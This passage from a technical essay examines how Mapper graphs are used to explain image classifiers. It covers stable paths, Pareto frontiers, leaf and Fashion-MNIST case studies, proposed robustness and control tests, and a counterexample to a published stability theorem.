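A direct edge therefore never has a larger total distance than a detour, however weak the edge is. Suppose two nodes of 20 photographs share one photograph, and a third node of the same size shares five with each of them. The direct edge has a total of 0.974, and the detour through the third node has a total of 0.857 + 0.857 = 1.714. Adding up the distances would select the direct edge, which we have reason to distrust, whereas comparing each path's worst edge selects the detour.

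Looking only at the worst edge also has a drawback, because it ignores the distances of the other edges. A path with one edge at 0.85 and five at 0.3 has the same length and the same instability as a path with six edges at 0.85, although most people would trust the first path more. An analyst can show the difference by reporting the distance of every edge on the path.

### Finding every good compromise between length and stability

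The most stable path may be inconveniently long. Few readers would look through 15 nodes instead of four if the extra steps reduced the instability only from 0.70 to 0.69. Arendt and colleagues therefore compute the Pareto frontier, the set of paths with the best trade-offs between length and stability.

Pareto-optimality comes from problems with two competing goals. Here, the goals are to minimize a path's number of edges and its instability. Under the definition in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020), one path dominates another if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. A path is Pareto-optimal if no other path dominates it.

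The algorithm keeps a list of paths, which is empty at the start, and repeats these steps:

1. Find a shortest path between the two ends, counting edges.
2. Record its length and the Steinhaus distance of its worst edge. If the list already has a path of the same length, replace it with the new one.
3. Delete every edge in the graph whose distance is at least as large as that of the worst edge.
4. Return to the first step, unless the two ends are no longer connected.

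The following example uses six nodes of 20 photographs each. *S* is a node of sneakers and *T* is a node of ankle boots. They share one photograph, so an edge connects them. Two other routes from *S* to *T* have two edges each. Neighbouring nodes share four photographs on the route through *N* and five on the route through *M*. A three-edge route passes through *P* and *Q*, and neighbouring nodes on it share ten photographs.

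| Round | Shortest path found | Edges | Worst edge | Edges deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *S*–*T* | 1 | 1 − 1/39 = 0.974 | *S*–*T* |
| 2 | *S*–*N*–*T* | 2 | 1 − 4/36 = 0.889 | *S*–*N*, *N*–*T* |
| 3 | *S*–*M*–*T* | 2 | 1 − 5/35 = 0.857 | *S*–*M*, *M*–*T* |
| 4 | *S*–*P*–*Q*–*T* | 3 | 1 − 10/30 = 0.667 | *S*–*P*, *P*–*Q*, *Q*–*T* |

In round 3, the path through *M* replaces the path through *N*, because both have two edges and the path through *M* is more stable. After round 4, no path connects *S* to *T*, and the algorithm stops. The final list contains three paths, of one, two and three edges.

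In round 2, the search could just as well have found the path through *M* first, and the frontier would have been the same. In that case, the algorithm would have deleted all edges with a distance of 0.857 or more, including both of *N*'s edges, so it would never have added the path through *N* to the list.

Each deletion leaves only edges better than the worst edge of the path just found, so each new path is more stable than the previous one. Deleting edges can't create a shorter route, so the paths never get shorter. When the algorithm moves on from two-edge paths to three-edge paths, no two-edge path is more stable than the last one it recorded. The final path is the most stable path, because deleting its worst edge, along with any others as bad or worse, leaves no route between the two groups.

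The algorithm also takes little computation. Each round deletes at least one edge, so a graph with 5,000 edges needs at most 5,000 searches, and usually far fewer. Path problems with two goals can be much harder in general. When each edge has two weights and both add up along the path, the number of Pareto-optimal paths can grow exponentially with the number of nodes, according to *Approximate bi-criteria search by efficient representation of subsets of the Pareto-optimal frontier* (2020). Here one of the criteria is the number of edges. A path that never repeats a node has fewer edges than the graph has nodes, and the algorithm keeps only one path of each length, so the list stays short.

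Keeping one path per length leaves out some alternatives. Two paths can have the same length and instability but pass through quite different photographs, and the list will show only one of them.

### Choosing a path from the frontier

Arendt and colleagues suggest looking for a large drop in instability from one path on the frontier to the next. To see why a drop matters, suppose the analyst ignores all edges with a distance above a threshold chosen in advance and takes the shortest remaining path. That path depends on the threshold.

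| Edges | Instability | Thresholds at which this is the shortest path | Width of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.974 up to 1 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.857 up to 0.974 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 up to 0.857 | 0.190 |

The width of each range is the drop in instability from the previous path or, for the direct edge, the gap between 0.974 and 1. The direct edge is the answer only if the analyst accepts almost any edge. The three-edge path is the answer over the widest range, so it depends least on the analyst's exact threshold. This reasoning comes from persistent homology, a branch of topological data analysis that treats a feature as more trustworthy the longer it persists as a threshold changes.

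The three-edge path is a sensible choice in this example because it is only two edges longer than the direct link, and each node along it shares half of its photographs with the next. The frontier for the clothing graph has its large drop at a path length of 12, and the next section describes the photographs along that path.

The rule leaves room for judgement, since nobody has defined how large a drop must be. The same gain in shared photographs also produces a larger drop in the Steinhaus distance when the overlap is already high. For two nodes of 20 photographs each, going from five shared photographs to ten lowers the distance by 0.190, but going from ten to 15 lowers it by 0.267.

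Short paths are also at a disadvantage in stability. Suppose every node contains *n* photographs and the two end nodes share none. A path with *k* edges must replace all *n* of the original photographs in *k* steps, so at least one step must replace at least *n*/*k* of them. The instability is therefore at least 2/(*k* + 1), which is 0.667 for two edges, 0.5 for three and 0.154 for 12. It would be unfair to reject a two-edge path for being less stable than a 12-edge one.

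Arendt and colleagues also applied the algorithm to films, where the results are easy to judge. They used a public dataset of 20 million ratings, treated each film as the set of people who had rated it, and looked for a gradual sequence of films from *Mulan* to *Moulin Rouge*. In the preprint, a path of four films came after a large drop in instability and went through *The Little Mermaid* and *Shrek*. They considered this path a decent compromise, as the most stable one had ten films.

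That longer path includes an abrupt step from *The Lion King* to *Pulp Fiction*. Both were popular films from 1994, so presumably many people rated both. A strong edge shows that two sets share many members, but the reader still has to find out why.

For the 2025 version, Arendt and colleagues repeated the search on a random sample of 4,000 films instead of the 12,998 used before. The four-film path now went through *Dumbo* and *The Sound of Music*, and the most stable path had eight films instead of ten. The sample probably left out some of the films on the original paths. Stability here concerns the overlap between nodes in the graph, and it doesn't guarantee that the same path will appear after a large part of the data is removed. A later section covers theorems about how much the edge distances can move under smaller changes.

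Stable paths and escape routes can also be combined. Saul and Arendt's original search ignored the strength of the edges, but an analyst can first delete the weak edges, meaning those above a chosen distance such as 0.9, and then build the tree of escape routes from the remaining edges. If the input's node loses all its edges, every escape route from it began with a weak edge.

### Interesting paths

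Escape routes and stable paths are both meant to be fairly short. Arendt and colleagues say that they prefer shorter paths because they assume these give the most succinct explanations. Kalyanaraman, Kamruzzaman and Krishnamoorthy (2017), in *Interesting Paths in the Mapper*, had a different aim. They wanted to find long paths along which some quantity keeps rising, and to find them without choosing the ends in advance. (Krishnamoorthy is an author of both papers.)

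The main application was crop science. Suppose the quantity of interest is a plant's growth rate, and the graph's lenses are humidity and days since planting. The method calculates the average growth rate in each node, then points every edge from the node with the lower average to the node with the higher one. The edge's weight is the difference between the two averages.

Each edge also gets a signature, which records whether each lens value rises or falls along it. For example, humidity might fall while the number of days rises. An interesting path follows the arrows and has the same signature on every edge, so growth keeps increasing while each lens value either keeps rising or keeps falling.

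The score of a path with *k* edges is

*w*₁ log 2 + *w*₂ log 3 + … + *w*ₖ log(*k* + 1),

where *w*₁ is the weight of its first edge, *w*₂ that of its second, and so on. Later edges count for more, which favours long paths. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.3 on a single edge scores 0.21, while the same rise spread evenly over three edges scores 0.32. Kalyanaraman and colleagues chose this formula partly because plants that have a growth spurt late in the season may be more interesting to a plant scientist than plants that grow steadily.

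If every edge points strictly from a lower to a higher average, the graph has no directed cycles, and a program can find the best path efficiently. For each edge and each path length, it computes the best score of any path of that length ending at that edge, using the results for paths one edge shorter. But averages are noisy, so the order of two nodes with nearly equal averages could easily have been reversed. The method therefore has an option to let paths cross edges between such nodes in either direction. This can create cycles, and the problem is NP-complete for graphs with cycles, so no known efficient method always finds the best path.

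In one test, Kalyanaraman and colleagues analysed daily measurements of a variety of maize grown in Kansas and Nebraska over a 100-day season. The method found two long paths, one of plants from Kansas and the other of plants from Nebraska, although it was given no location data. The researchers treated the difference as a starting point for hypotheses about humidity and growth.

The same method could be useful for a classifier if the rising quantity were the predicted probability of ankle boot. A stable path from sneakers to boots has strong edges, but the boot probability need not increase at each step, so the path may pass through sandals or turn back toward sneakers. An interesting path would show photographs with steadily higher boot probabilities.

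On the other hand, the search for interesting paths doesn't account for overlap between nodes. Kalyanaraman and colleagues say they don't address the stability of the paths they find, so a long, high-scoring path could depend on a single photograph shared by two nodes. Deleting the weak edges before the search would reduce this risk. The maize results don't show how well the combination would work on a classifier, where the average probability may jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in a single step, leaving no gradual rise to follow.

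## Reading a path: leaf images and clothing images

A path search returns a list of nodes. To read the path, a person looks at the inputs in each node and the inputs that neighbouring nodes share, and asks what changes along the way. Saul and Arendt did this for a model of leaf species and then for a model of clothing photographs. Arendt and colleagues later used stable paths to study the clothing photographs again. The pictures in these examples are persuasive, and readers can easily conclude more from them than the graph supports.

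### What a reader can conclude from each part of the graph

| Part of the graph | What a reader can conclude | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Its inputs have lens values in the same cover set, and the clustering algorithm grouped them as similar | The model can't tell them apart |
| Edge | At least one input belongs to both nodes | The other inputs in the two nodes are alike |
| Region | Linked nodes have the same most common class | Every input in them belongs to that class |
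| Disconnected piece | No chain of shared inputs leads out of it | In-between inputs don't exist outside the dataset |
| Path | Each node shares inputs with the next | The two ends have anything in common |

The last row is easy to forget when looking at a series of pictures. If three nodes contain inputs {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 7}, each node shares an input with the next, but the first and last have none in common. On a grid with 50% overlap, a photograph normally belongs to at most four nodes, so none can appear in every node of a 13-node path.

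The meaning of an edge also depends on the cover. With the ranked-prediction cover, an edge is evidence that the model is uncertain about the inputs the two groups share, but with a UMAP grid the model may classify all the shared inputs with high confidence.

The class counts in the published figures appear to use the true labels, not the predictions, so a mixed node doesn't necessarily contain errors. In a grid node with 30 sneakers and ten ankle boots, the model may have labelled all 40 correctly by a small margin. Readers need to see the predicted class next to the true one to tell.

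### A chestnut leaf

The leaf data come from a public collection of 30 species. Saul and Arendt kept ten of the largest classes and left out five others, including maple and hawthorn, because the leaves of those five were very different from the rest. This simplified the demonstration, but it probably also removed some of the easiest species to classify, so the graph may show more confusion than one built from a random choice of species.

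The leaf classifier was a logistic regression that took 14 measurements of each leaf, such as lobedness, elongation and smoothness. It classified 91.5% of the test leaves correctly. The model never received the photographs, so a detail that stands out in a picture may not correspond to any of the measurements.

In the drawing of the whole graph, the more pointed leaves (hackberry, primrose, chestnut and saucer magnolia) are mostly near the bottom and the rounder ones (hazel, bougainvillea and birch) near the top. Spindle and cork oak connect the two groups. This connection is more meaningful than the positions on the page, which depend on the drawing program. Saul and Arendt thought the connection made sense because spindle and cork oak leaves share characteristics with both groups.

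Saul and Arendt then picked one chestnut leaf that the model had classified correctly but with low confidence. Four classes had probabilities above 0.1: chestnut, cork oak, primrose and spindle. From the photograph, they thought the leaf could easily pass for a saucer magnolia or a hazel, neither of which is among the four. The model's likely alternatives for this leaf were therefore different from a person's. This is useful to know, but the probabilities are enough to show it without a graph.

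The leaf belonged to two nodes and was the only chestnut in either. Saul and Arendt found this surprising, but the rules of the cover help explain it. Since the model's first choice for the leaf was chestnut, one of the nodes must come from *C*(chestnut, 1), the set of leaves the model predicts to be chestnuts. Either the leaf is alone in that node, or the model mistook every other leaf in it for a chestnut.

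The other node must come from the set of a lower-ranked class, such as *C*(cork oak, 2). The model's second choice for every leaf in that set is cork oak. A primrose and a spindle could both be there even if the model classified each correctly. A leaf may therefore share a node with the chestnut because the model confused it with a chestnut, or only because the two leaves have the same second choice. Saul and Arendt show the leaves from both nodes together, which makes it hard to tell these cases apart.

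It is a little puzzling that the leaf belongs to only two nodes. With four classes above the threshold, it should belong to at least three if the cover uses three ranks, as it does in their illustration of the method. This suggests that the graph used only two ranks. If so, the leaf's third and fourth classes had no effect on its place in the graph.

Saul and Arendt found chestnut's three neighbouring classes by looking at nodes without chestnuts that are linked to a node with chestnuts. Of the three, only primrose is also among the four likely classes for the chosen leaf. The lists differ partly because one describes the whole chestnut region and the other a single unusual leaf.

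The rule for finding neighbours also misses some close relationships. Spindle leaves share a node with the chosen chestnut leaf, but spindle isn't listed as a neighbouring class because the rule excludes any node that contains a chestnut leaf. Finding the classes the model may confuse with chestnut therefore means looking inside the chestnut region as well as around it.

The chosen leaf's nodes have no direct link to the other nodes with chestnuts, so the chestnut region has at least two parts. The five-node escape route mentioned earlier connects two of these parts. It goes from chestnuts through primroses and back to chestnuts, then ends at saucer magnolia. The chestnut pictured later in the route looks completely different from the first one.

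Saul and Arendt describe such routes as a series of small changes that turn a leaf of one class into a leaf of another. They point out that the saucer magnolias and primroses on this route are similarly pointed. A second route has the same first two steps but then reaches a different group of chestnuts, which look like the neighbouring primroses and hackberries. They see the leaves along this second route change gradually from rounder to more pointed.

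The chestnuts on the first route change abruptly, so the route is weak evidence for a gradual transformation. It is better evidence that the chestnut class contains groups of leaves that look quite different, with primroses between them in the graph. This could help someone decide which leaves to collect next, because an unusual kind of chestnut may need more training examples.

The change from round to pointed on the second route is plausible, but Saul and Arendt judged it by eye from a small number of leaves. A simple check would be to average each of the 14 measurements within each node and see whether any of them, such as elongation, rises or falls steadily along the route.

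Saul and Arendt displayed each path in two ways, by showing the leaves in each node and by showing the leaves in each edge. They didn't settle which works better. The nodes show the variety of inputs at each step, while the edges show the inputs that connect one step to the next. I would look at the edges first when checking a surprising connection.

The clothing graph has a small connection between sandals and bags, which Saul and Arendt attribute to bulky sandals and strappy bags. The photographs in the connecting edges would show whether that is right.

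### The clothing model and its accuracy

Both clothing models start from photographs of 28 by 28 pixels. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the 784 pixel values to 100 numbers, which give each photograph's position along the 100 directions in which the photographs vary most. A logistic regression then predicts one of ten classes from these numbers. The graphs come from UMAP and a grid, as described earlier.

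The two models are nearly the same, but Saul and Arendt report 84.8% accuracy on the test set, while Arendt and colleagues report 93%. On 10,000 test images, those accuracies correspond to 1,520 and 700 mistakes.

This can be checked against the results in the dataset's original paper. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) tested many standard classifiers on the same split of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, training each one five times and averaging the results.

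| Model | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression after PCA, Saul and Arendt | 84.8% |
| Logistic regression after PCA, Arendt and colleagues | 93% |
| Logistic regression on pixels, five settings, Xiao and colleagues | 83.6% to 84.2% |
| Best classifier of any kind in the benchmark, Xiao and colleagues | 89.7% |

The 84.8% figure is close to the benchmark, while 93% is higher than the score of every classifier in it, including those that can learn much more complicated patterns. The benchmark's best classifier was a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary.

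PCA is unlikely to explain the gap. Each of its 100 numbers is a weighted sum of pixels (after subtracting an average). Logistic regression then takes weighted sums of those numbers, so the combined model still computes one weighted sum of pixels per class and can't represent anything that logistic regression on the raw pixels couldn't. PCA might reduce overfitting a little, but a gain of nearly nine percentage points would be very unusual. The later work also mentions five-fold cross-validation during training, which can help choose a setting but doesn't make the model more flexible.

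The 93% figure already appears in the preprint, and neither version explains it. It may be a reporting mistake. It may also come from a different dataset, since logistic regression gets about 91% on MNIST, an older set of handwritten digits, in the benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, but this is only a guess.

A mistake in the number would not affect the graph or its paths. But if the graph came from a different kind of model, conclusions that rely on the model being a logistic regression may be wrong. Someone could check by rerunning the released code and measuring the accuracy. Until then, 84.8% is the more believable figure for this method.

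### From sneakers to ankle boots

The path in the 2018 demonstration starts among the sneakers, passes through the ankle boots and ends among the sandals. Saul and Arendt chose a path through all three regions, so the order of the classes is not a finding about the model.

Every node on this path contains all three kinds of shoe. In the first node, all three kinds are low-cut. As ankle boots become more common, the sneakers and sandals also reach higher up the ankle. Towards the sandal region, the boots and sandals have higher heels, and the sandals have less material. By the middle of that region, both boots and sandals include shoes with heels.

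Arendt and colleagues compared two paths from sneakers to ankle boots, the shortest path and a more stable one of length 12. The preprint labels the lengths of its clothing paths as numbers of edges, which would give the longer path 13 nodes. (For the films, the same work uses "length" for the number of films.)

Both paths begin with nodes that contain mostly sneakers and sneaker-like sandals. Ankle boots then become more common, and the shoes in all three classes have higher tops or high heels. On the stable path, Arendt and colleagues see a slow transition from sneakers to boots, with some sandals throughout. They call the sneakers and ankle boots near the middle indistinguishable ("nearly indistinguishable" in the preprint).

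The paper says that stable paths provide "improved explanations", but it describes the overall change in much the same way for both paths. The clearest advantage of the stable path is that its weakest edge has more overlap, so a reader has better reason to trust each connection. The paper doesn't test whether people understand the model better after seeing the stable path.

How slow the transition looks also depends on the grid, because smaller cells put more nodes between the same two groups. On the same UMAP plane, using 30 intervals per side, as in 2018, instead of 40 would shorten a 12-step path to about nine steps and make the transition look faster.

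The layout of the pictures can also mislead. Each row represents a node and each column a class, and the figure shows one photograph for each class present, with a count of that class's photographs in the node. In a node with 60 sneakers and two ankle boots, the boots would take up as much space as the sneakers. The counts therefore show more accurately how the mixture changes, and a few randomly chosen photographs per class would show appearance better than one.

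### From the pictures to the model

In the preprint, Arendt and colleagues say that the two paths give valuable insight into why the model makes a decision and can help people decide whether to trust it. The 2025 version leaves out this passage. The photographs show shoes getting taller along the paths, but they don't show whether the model relies on height.

There are good reasons to think it might. The shoes get taller in all three classes, so the pattern isn't just a change from sneakers to boots. Height is also easy for a linear model to use because Xiao and colleagues trimmed the background of each photograph, scaled the longer side to 28 pixels and centred the result. A low sneaker therefore leaves more rows empty above and below it than a boot does, and a weighted sum of pixels can pick up that difference.

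But the graph would probably show some of this pattern even if the model didn't use height. Within each cell of the grid, the clustering step groups photographs that look alike, so it can put tall sneakers in the same nodes as ankle boots based on appearance alone.

For a logistic regression, an analyst can check this more directly by converting the model's 100 weights for each class back into weights on the 784 pixels, then subtracting the sneaker weights from the ankle boot weights. The result is an image showing which pixels push the model towards "ankle boot". If height matters as the path suggests, many of the pixels above a typical low sneaker should have positive weights.

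The preprint also suggests that the model could confuse white stripes on sneakers and boots with the empty spaces in sandals. This explanation is more specific than height, and it is plausible given how the images were prepared. The original product photographs have a light grey background, and Xiao and colleagues inverted the brightness, so both the background and a white stripe have values near zero. The model may therefore receive almost the same numbers for a stripe on a sneaker as for a gap between two straps. One could test this by filling in the stripe with the colour of the surrounding shoe and checking whether the sandal probability falls.

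The lookalike shoes near the middle of the stable path may reflect the dataset more than the model. Zalando, the online shop that supplied the photographs, had fashion experts assign each product a single category, and a second team reviewed the labels. Shrinking a photograph to 28 by 28 grey pixels removes much of the detail that distinguishes a high sneaker from an ankle boot. If two shoes look the same at that size but have different labels, any classifier that uses only the pixels will have difficulty labelling both correctly.

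Building a second graph from a more accurate classifier could help distinguish these explanations. If the same shoes still get similar probabilities for sneaker and ankle boot, the photographs or labels are probably ambiguous. If the better model gives each shoe a high probability for one of the two classes, the confusion came from the limits of logistic regression.

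## Checking that a path reflects the classifier

A path can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. The grid may link two groups by chance, UMAP may place unrelated photographs side by side, or the photographs may form a gradual series that almost any way of sorting them would show. The table gives a test for each problem.

| Possible cause | What the analyst would see | Test |
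|---|---|---|
| Number of bins, overlap or clustering setting | The path changes course or disappears at nearby settings | Rebuild the graph over a range of settings |
| The particular sample | The path depends on a few photographs | Rebuild the graph from random parts of the data |
| UMAP's random seed | A new layout gives a different path | Run UMAP again with other seeds |
| Distortion by UMAP | Neighbouring nodes have very different probabilities | Compare the original ten probabilities |
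| Structure in the photographs | A similar path appears without the trained model | Build graphs from the raw inputs and from models that have learned nothing |

Arendt and colleagues report none of these tests for their clothing paths. Both the preprint and the 2025 paper show a single graph built with one group of settings. Other researchers have varied the settings and the sample for Mapper graphs in general, so those two tests have some measured results. The remaining tests are proposals for checking a path explanation.

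### Changing the settings

In *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026) ran Mapper on about 2,100 points from a "Swiss roll", a sheet rolled into a spiral, with a hole cut in it. At resolutions of 8 and 15 intervals, the graph had one loop, which they count as correct. At 25 intervals, it had 11. Each extra loop gives some pairs of nodes a second path between them, which may be a shortcut.

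They also compared ordinary Mapper with Ball Mapper, a variant that has no lens and covers the data with balls of a fixed radius. On 1,797 images of handwritten digits, ordinary Mapper produced a graph in 12 disconnected pieces, while Ball Mapper produced a single piece with 11,054 loops. Whether a path existed between two groups of digits could therefore depend on the variant.

In *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms*, Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues found that adding a single interval can change a Mapper graph's shape. They sampled 1,000 points from two noisy rings, one inside the other. With an odd number of intervals, the inner ring started to appear as a loop somewhere between 7 and 13 intervals, depending on the overlap. With an even number, it seems to have needed about 14, so an analyst who went from 11 intervals to 12 could lose the loop, which is a real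 feature of the data.

Another test used 5,000 points from two rings and varied DBSCAN's distance ε. Between 0.06 and 0.09, the main structure stayed the same and only small stray pieces disappeared. The loop for the inner ring vanished at about 0.32, and the two rings began to merge at about 0.45. Once they merge, the graph has paths between previously unconnected rings.

These changes tend to come in jumps. *GK-Mapper* (2026) explains why for a version of Mapper in which points belong to clusters to different degrees. An edge can appear or disappear only when some point's degree of membership crosses a cut-off. In one test, raising the setting that controls how much clusters blend from 2.0 to 2.2 changed no edges. A path may survive a small change only because the change was too small to move any point's membership across the cut-off, so an analyst should try a wide range of settings.

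*MOUNTAINEER* (2024), a tool that uses Mapper to compare explanations of individual predictions, chooses its settings automatically based on how stable the resulting graph is. This is a sensible way to avoid fragile graphs, but the most stable graph may not show what a user wants to know.

The nodes change with the settings, so to compare paths across settings, the analyst can fix two photographs as the ends, such as a typical sneaker and a typical ankle boot, and search between the nodes that contain them in each graph. The paths will often have different lengths, so matching them node by node won't work. The analyst can more easily compare which classes the paths pass through, how the boot probability changes along them, and how many photographs they share.

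### Resampling the data

Belchí and colleagues define instability as the share of data points that would change their place in the graph if it came from a different sample. They pair up the nodes of the two graphs as well as possible, then count every point that belongs to a different combination of nodes. The result lies between 0 and 1. To estimate it from one dataset:

1. Split the data into *k* equal parts.
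2. Leave out each part in turn and build a Mapper graph from the rest, which gives *k* graphs.
3. For each pair of graphs, calculate the share of their common points that changed place.
4. Average over all the pairs.

With 60,000 photographs and ten parts, each graph uses 54,000 photographs and each pair of graphs has 48,000 in common. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45. (The paper's text divides by *k*(*k* + 1)/2, which would make the average about 18% too low for ten parts.)

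In their experiments on artificial data, instability fell as they increased the sample from 200 points to 51,200, and rose when they divided the same number of points among more bins. They also prove that instability approaches zero as the sample grows if the cover stays fixed, the clustering method has a single best answer in every bin, and some technical conditions hold. Their analysis suggests avoiding low overlap between bins. It also suggests avoiding clusters whose boundaries run through dense regions, because a small shift in such a boundary reassigns many points.

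This measure is useful for choosing settings, and Belchí and colleagues suggest looking for settings where instability reaches a local minimum. But it describes the whole graph, and a path can depend on a tiny part of it. If one photograph is the only link between two regions and it changes place, the path is lost, but this adds only 1/48,000 to the distance between two graphs, so the measure hardly changes.

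A path therefore needs its own resampling test. One could build 100 graphs, each from a random 90% of the photographs, and search for a path between the same two end photographs every time. One could then record how often a path exists, how much its worst edge varies, and how often each of the other photographs appears on it. If a sandal lies on the path in 95% of the graphs whose samples included it, a reader can take it more seriously than one that appears in only 12%.

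Drawing photographs without replacement is more suitable here than bootstrap resampling, which draws with replacement and so creates duplicates. If DBSCAN requires five photographs for a dense region, one photograph drawn five or more times makes a dense region by itself. In a bootstrap sample of 60,000 photographs, about 220 photographs would be drawn that often.

The analyst must also decide whether to retrain the classifier for each sample. Keeping it fixed tests whether the path reliably describes this classifier, while retraining tests whether other classifiers trained the same way would give a similar path.

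A stable graph can still be wrong. Sen and colleagues built graphs from 50 bootstrap samples of the Swiss roll and calculated how much the number of loops varied, as a percentage of its average. The variation was 14.9% for ordinary Mapper and 8.8% for Ball Mapper. Ball Mapper was more stable, but its graphs had hundreds of loops when the correct number was one or two. Sen and colleagues distinguish unstable graphs from "stably wrong" ones, and resampling can detect only the unstable ones.

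### Checking the UMAP projection

UMAP arranges the points partly at random, so a different seed usually gives a somewhat different layout. Even rotating the layout, which preserves all distances, can change the graph, because the grid's squares stay aligned with the axes and divide the photographs differently. Ten runs with different seeds would show how much of a path depends on the layout.

Even if all ten runs agree, they may all contain the same error, because reducing ten probabilities to two coordinates can place photographs with quite different probabilities close together. To check an edge, the analyst can look up the original probabilities of the photographs in both nodes. If the average boot probability is 0.05 in one node and 0.80 in the next, the path skips most of the transition, and the analyst should look more closely at the photographs the two nodes share.

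UMAP can also separate photographs with similar probabilities, so a path between them may take a detour or not exist at all. A simple check is to find each photograph's 15 nearest neighbours by the original probabilities and count how many are still among its 15 nearest on the plane. If few remain for photographs near a gap in the graph, the projection may have caused the gap.

UMAP can also make a path misleading, because it adjusts distances to the local spacing of the data. If thousands of sneakers have probabilities between 0.999 and 1, UMAP can spread them over a wide area. Several steps of a path may then cross this area, and the sneakers might get darker or taller along the way while the probabilities barely change. Printing the average probabilities beside each node would make this visible.

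If only two classes are of interest, a graph can use the difference between their probabilities as its lens instead of UMAP. A path that appears in both this graph and the UMAP graph is unlikely to be an artefact of the projection, although both graphs could still reflect patterns in the photographs that are unrelated to the model.

### Finding out whether the path needs the model

Because clustering alone can put similar shoes together, a path from the trained model needs something to compare it with.

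The simplest comparison is with a graph of the raw inputs. The analyst applies UMAP to the pixels instead of the probabilities, keeps the same grid and clustering settings, and searches for a path between the same two photographs. If the shoes also get taller along this path, the rise in height along the original path is weak evidence that the model uses height. The model may still use it, but the analyst can't tell from the graph.

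Another comparison uses the same trained model but clusters the photographs by its output probabilities instead of their pixels, so only the outputs determine which photographs share a node. If the shoes still get steadily taller from sneakers to boots, height at least varies with the outputs and isn't just a product of clustering by pixels.

A stricter control is to shuffle the class labels among the training photographs and retrain the classifier, so that it can't learn what a boot is. With ten equally common classes and plenty of photographs, a logistic regression would then give every class a probability of about 0.1. Its outputs would still be smooth functions of the pixels, so similar photographs would get similar outputs, and UMAP could stretch these tiny differences over the whole plane. A path through the Mapper graph built from these outputs might well show a gradual change from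 one kind of shoe to another. The original classifier's path should show something more than this before it is attributed to what the model has learned.

If the classifier is a flexible network, which can memorise shuffled labels, both graphs in the comparison should use held-out photographs.

An untrained model with random weights gives a similar comparison in less time. Its outputs also vary with the pixels, so it shows how much order the photographs and the network's structure produce without training. For a logistic regression, the weights must be random rather than zero, because zero weights give every photograph the same probabilities.

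Shuffling the model's predictions among the photographs, without changing the model itself, is too easy a test. It breaks any connection between a photograph and its probabilities, so almost any real model, even one that had learned nothing useful, would give a more orderly graph than the shuffled predictions.

Babus and Nasrin (2026) used controls of this kind for a different purpose in *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations*. They trained predictors on Mapper graphs, then compared them with versions in which they removed or rearranged the edges but kept the information about each node. If the predictions are just as good without the original edges, those edges weren't contributing much.

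The same idea could be used to test how people read paths. An analyst could show readers a real path and several control paths with the same endpoints, without saying which is which, and ask them to describe what changes along each one. If readers find an equally clear trend from short to tall in the controls, their description of the real path is little evidence about the classifier.

### Querying the model between nodes

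To see how the classifier treats inputs that fall between two neighbouring nodes, an analyst can blend a photograph from each node pixel by pixel, in varying proportions, and run the classifier on the blends. If the probabilities change smoothly from one photograph to the other, the step on the path is at least consistent with how the classifier behaves between them. If a completely different class appears halfway, the step leaves out a change in the classifier's prediction.

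For a logistic regression, this adds no new information, because the raw scores of a half-and-half blend are the averages of the two photographs' scores. The blend's probabilities can still be far from those of either photograph. Suppose one photograph has scores of 10 for sneaker, 0 for boot and 8 for sandal, and another has 0, 10 and 8. The model gives each a sandal probability of 0.12. Their blend has scores of 5, 5 and 8, so its sandal probability is 0.91. With a deep network, one would have to run the blends to find their scores.

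Blended images of shoes look like double exposures, so a model's response to them may be a poor guide to its response to real shoes. New photographs of shoes that fall between the two nodes would be a better test, if someone can find them.

### What the theorems guarantee

In the 2020 version of their preprint, Arendt and colleagues say their paths are "automatically stable" when the input data change slightly. They base this on a theorem about Steinhaus filtrations. A Steinhaus filtration is the series of graphs made by adding edges in order of increasing Steinhaus distance (along with triangles and larger groups, which have a similar distance).

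The theorem applies to two covers with the same number of sets, where the smallest set has *m* members and the sets can be paired so that the two in each pair differ by at most *α* members. According to the theorem, the two filtrations are then *α*/*m* interleaved, meaning that the distance for any edge or larger group differs by at most *α*/*m* between the two covers.

This isn't true in general. The following counterexample isn't in either version of the paper, but it is easy to check by hand. Let *A* = {1, …, 10} and *B* = {1, …, 11}. Remove 1 from *A* and 10 from *B* to get *A*′ = {2, …, 10} and *B*′ = {1, …, 9, 11}.

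| | Shared members | Members in total | Steinhaus distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | 10 | 11 | 1 − 10/11 = 0.091 |
| *A*′ and *B*′ | 8 | 11 | 1 − 8/11 = 0.273 |

Each set has lost one member, so *α* = 1. The smallest set is *A*′, with nine members, so *m* = 9 and the claimed bound is 1/9 = 0.111. But the distance has changed by 0.182, which exceeds that bound.

For a group of *S* sets, the proof bounds the change by *Sα* divided by the size of their union, then mistakenly replaces that size with *Sm*. This replacement is valid only if the union has at least *Sm* members, which is always true when the sets don't overlap. But the union of *A*′ and *B*′ has 11 members, and *Sm* is 18. Overlapping sets can have a union as small as *m*, so the bound for a single edge is the weaker 2*α*/*m*. In the example, that is 0.222, and the actual change is within it.

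The 2025 paper replaces this theorem with one about persistence diagrams. For connected pieces, a persistence diagram records the distance at which each piece joins another as edges are added to the graph. Arendt and colleagues show that two such diagrams differ by at most the largest change in Steinhaus distance under the best matching of the two graphs' nodes.

In the counterexample, the two nodes join at 0.091 before the change and at 0.273 after it. The usual measure of the difference between diagrams is here the smaller of two values. Matching the two events gives 0.182, and treating both as noise gives 0.136, half of the larger join value. The difference is therefore 0.136, above the old bound of 0.111 and below the new one of 0.182.

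The new theorem is sound, but it takes the changes in Steinhaus distance as given and doesn't limit how large they become when the analyst changes the grid or removes some photographs. It is also of little use when the number of nodes changes. If one graph has more nodes than the other, at least two of its nodes must share a partner in the matching, and the bound is at least the distance between those two.

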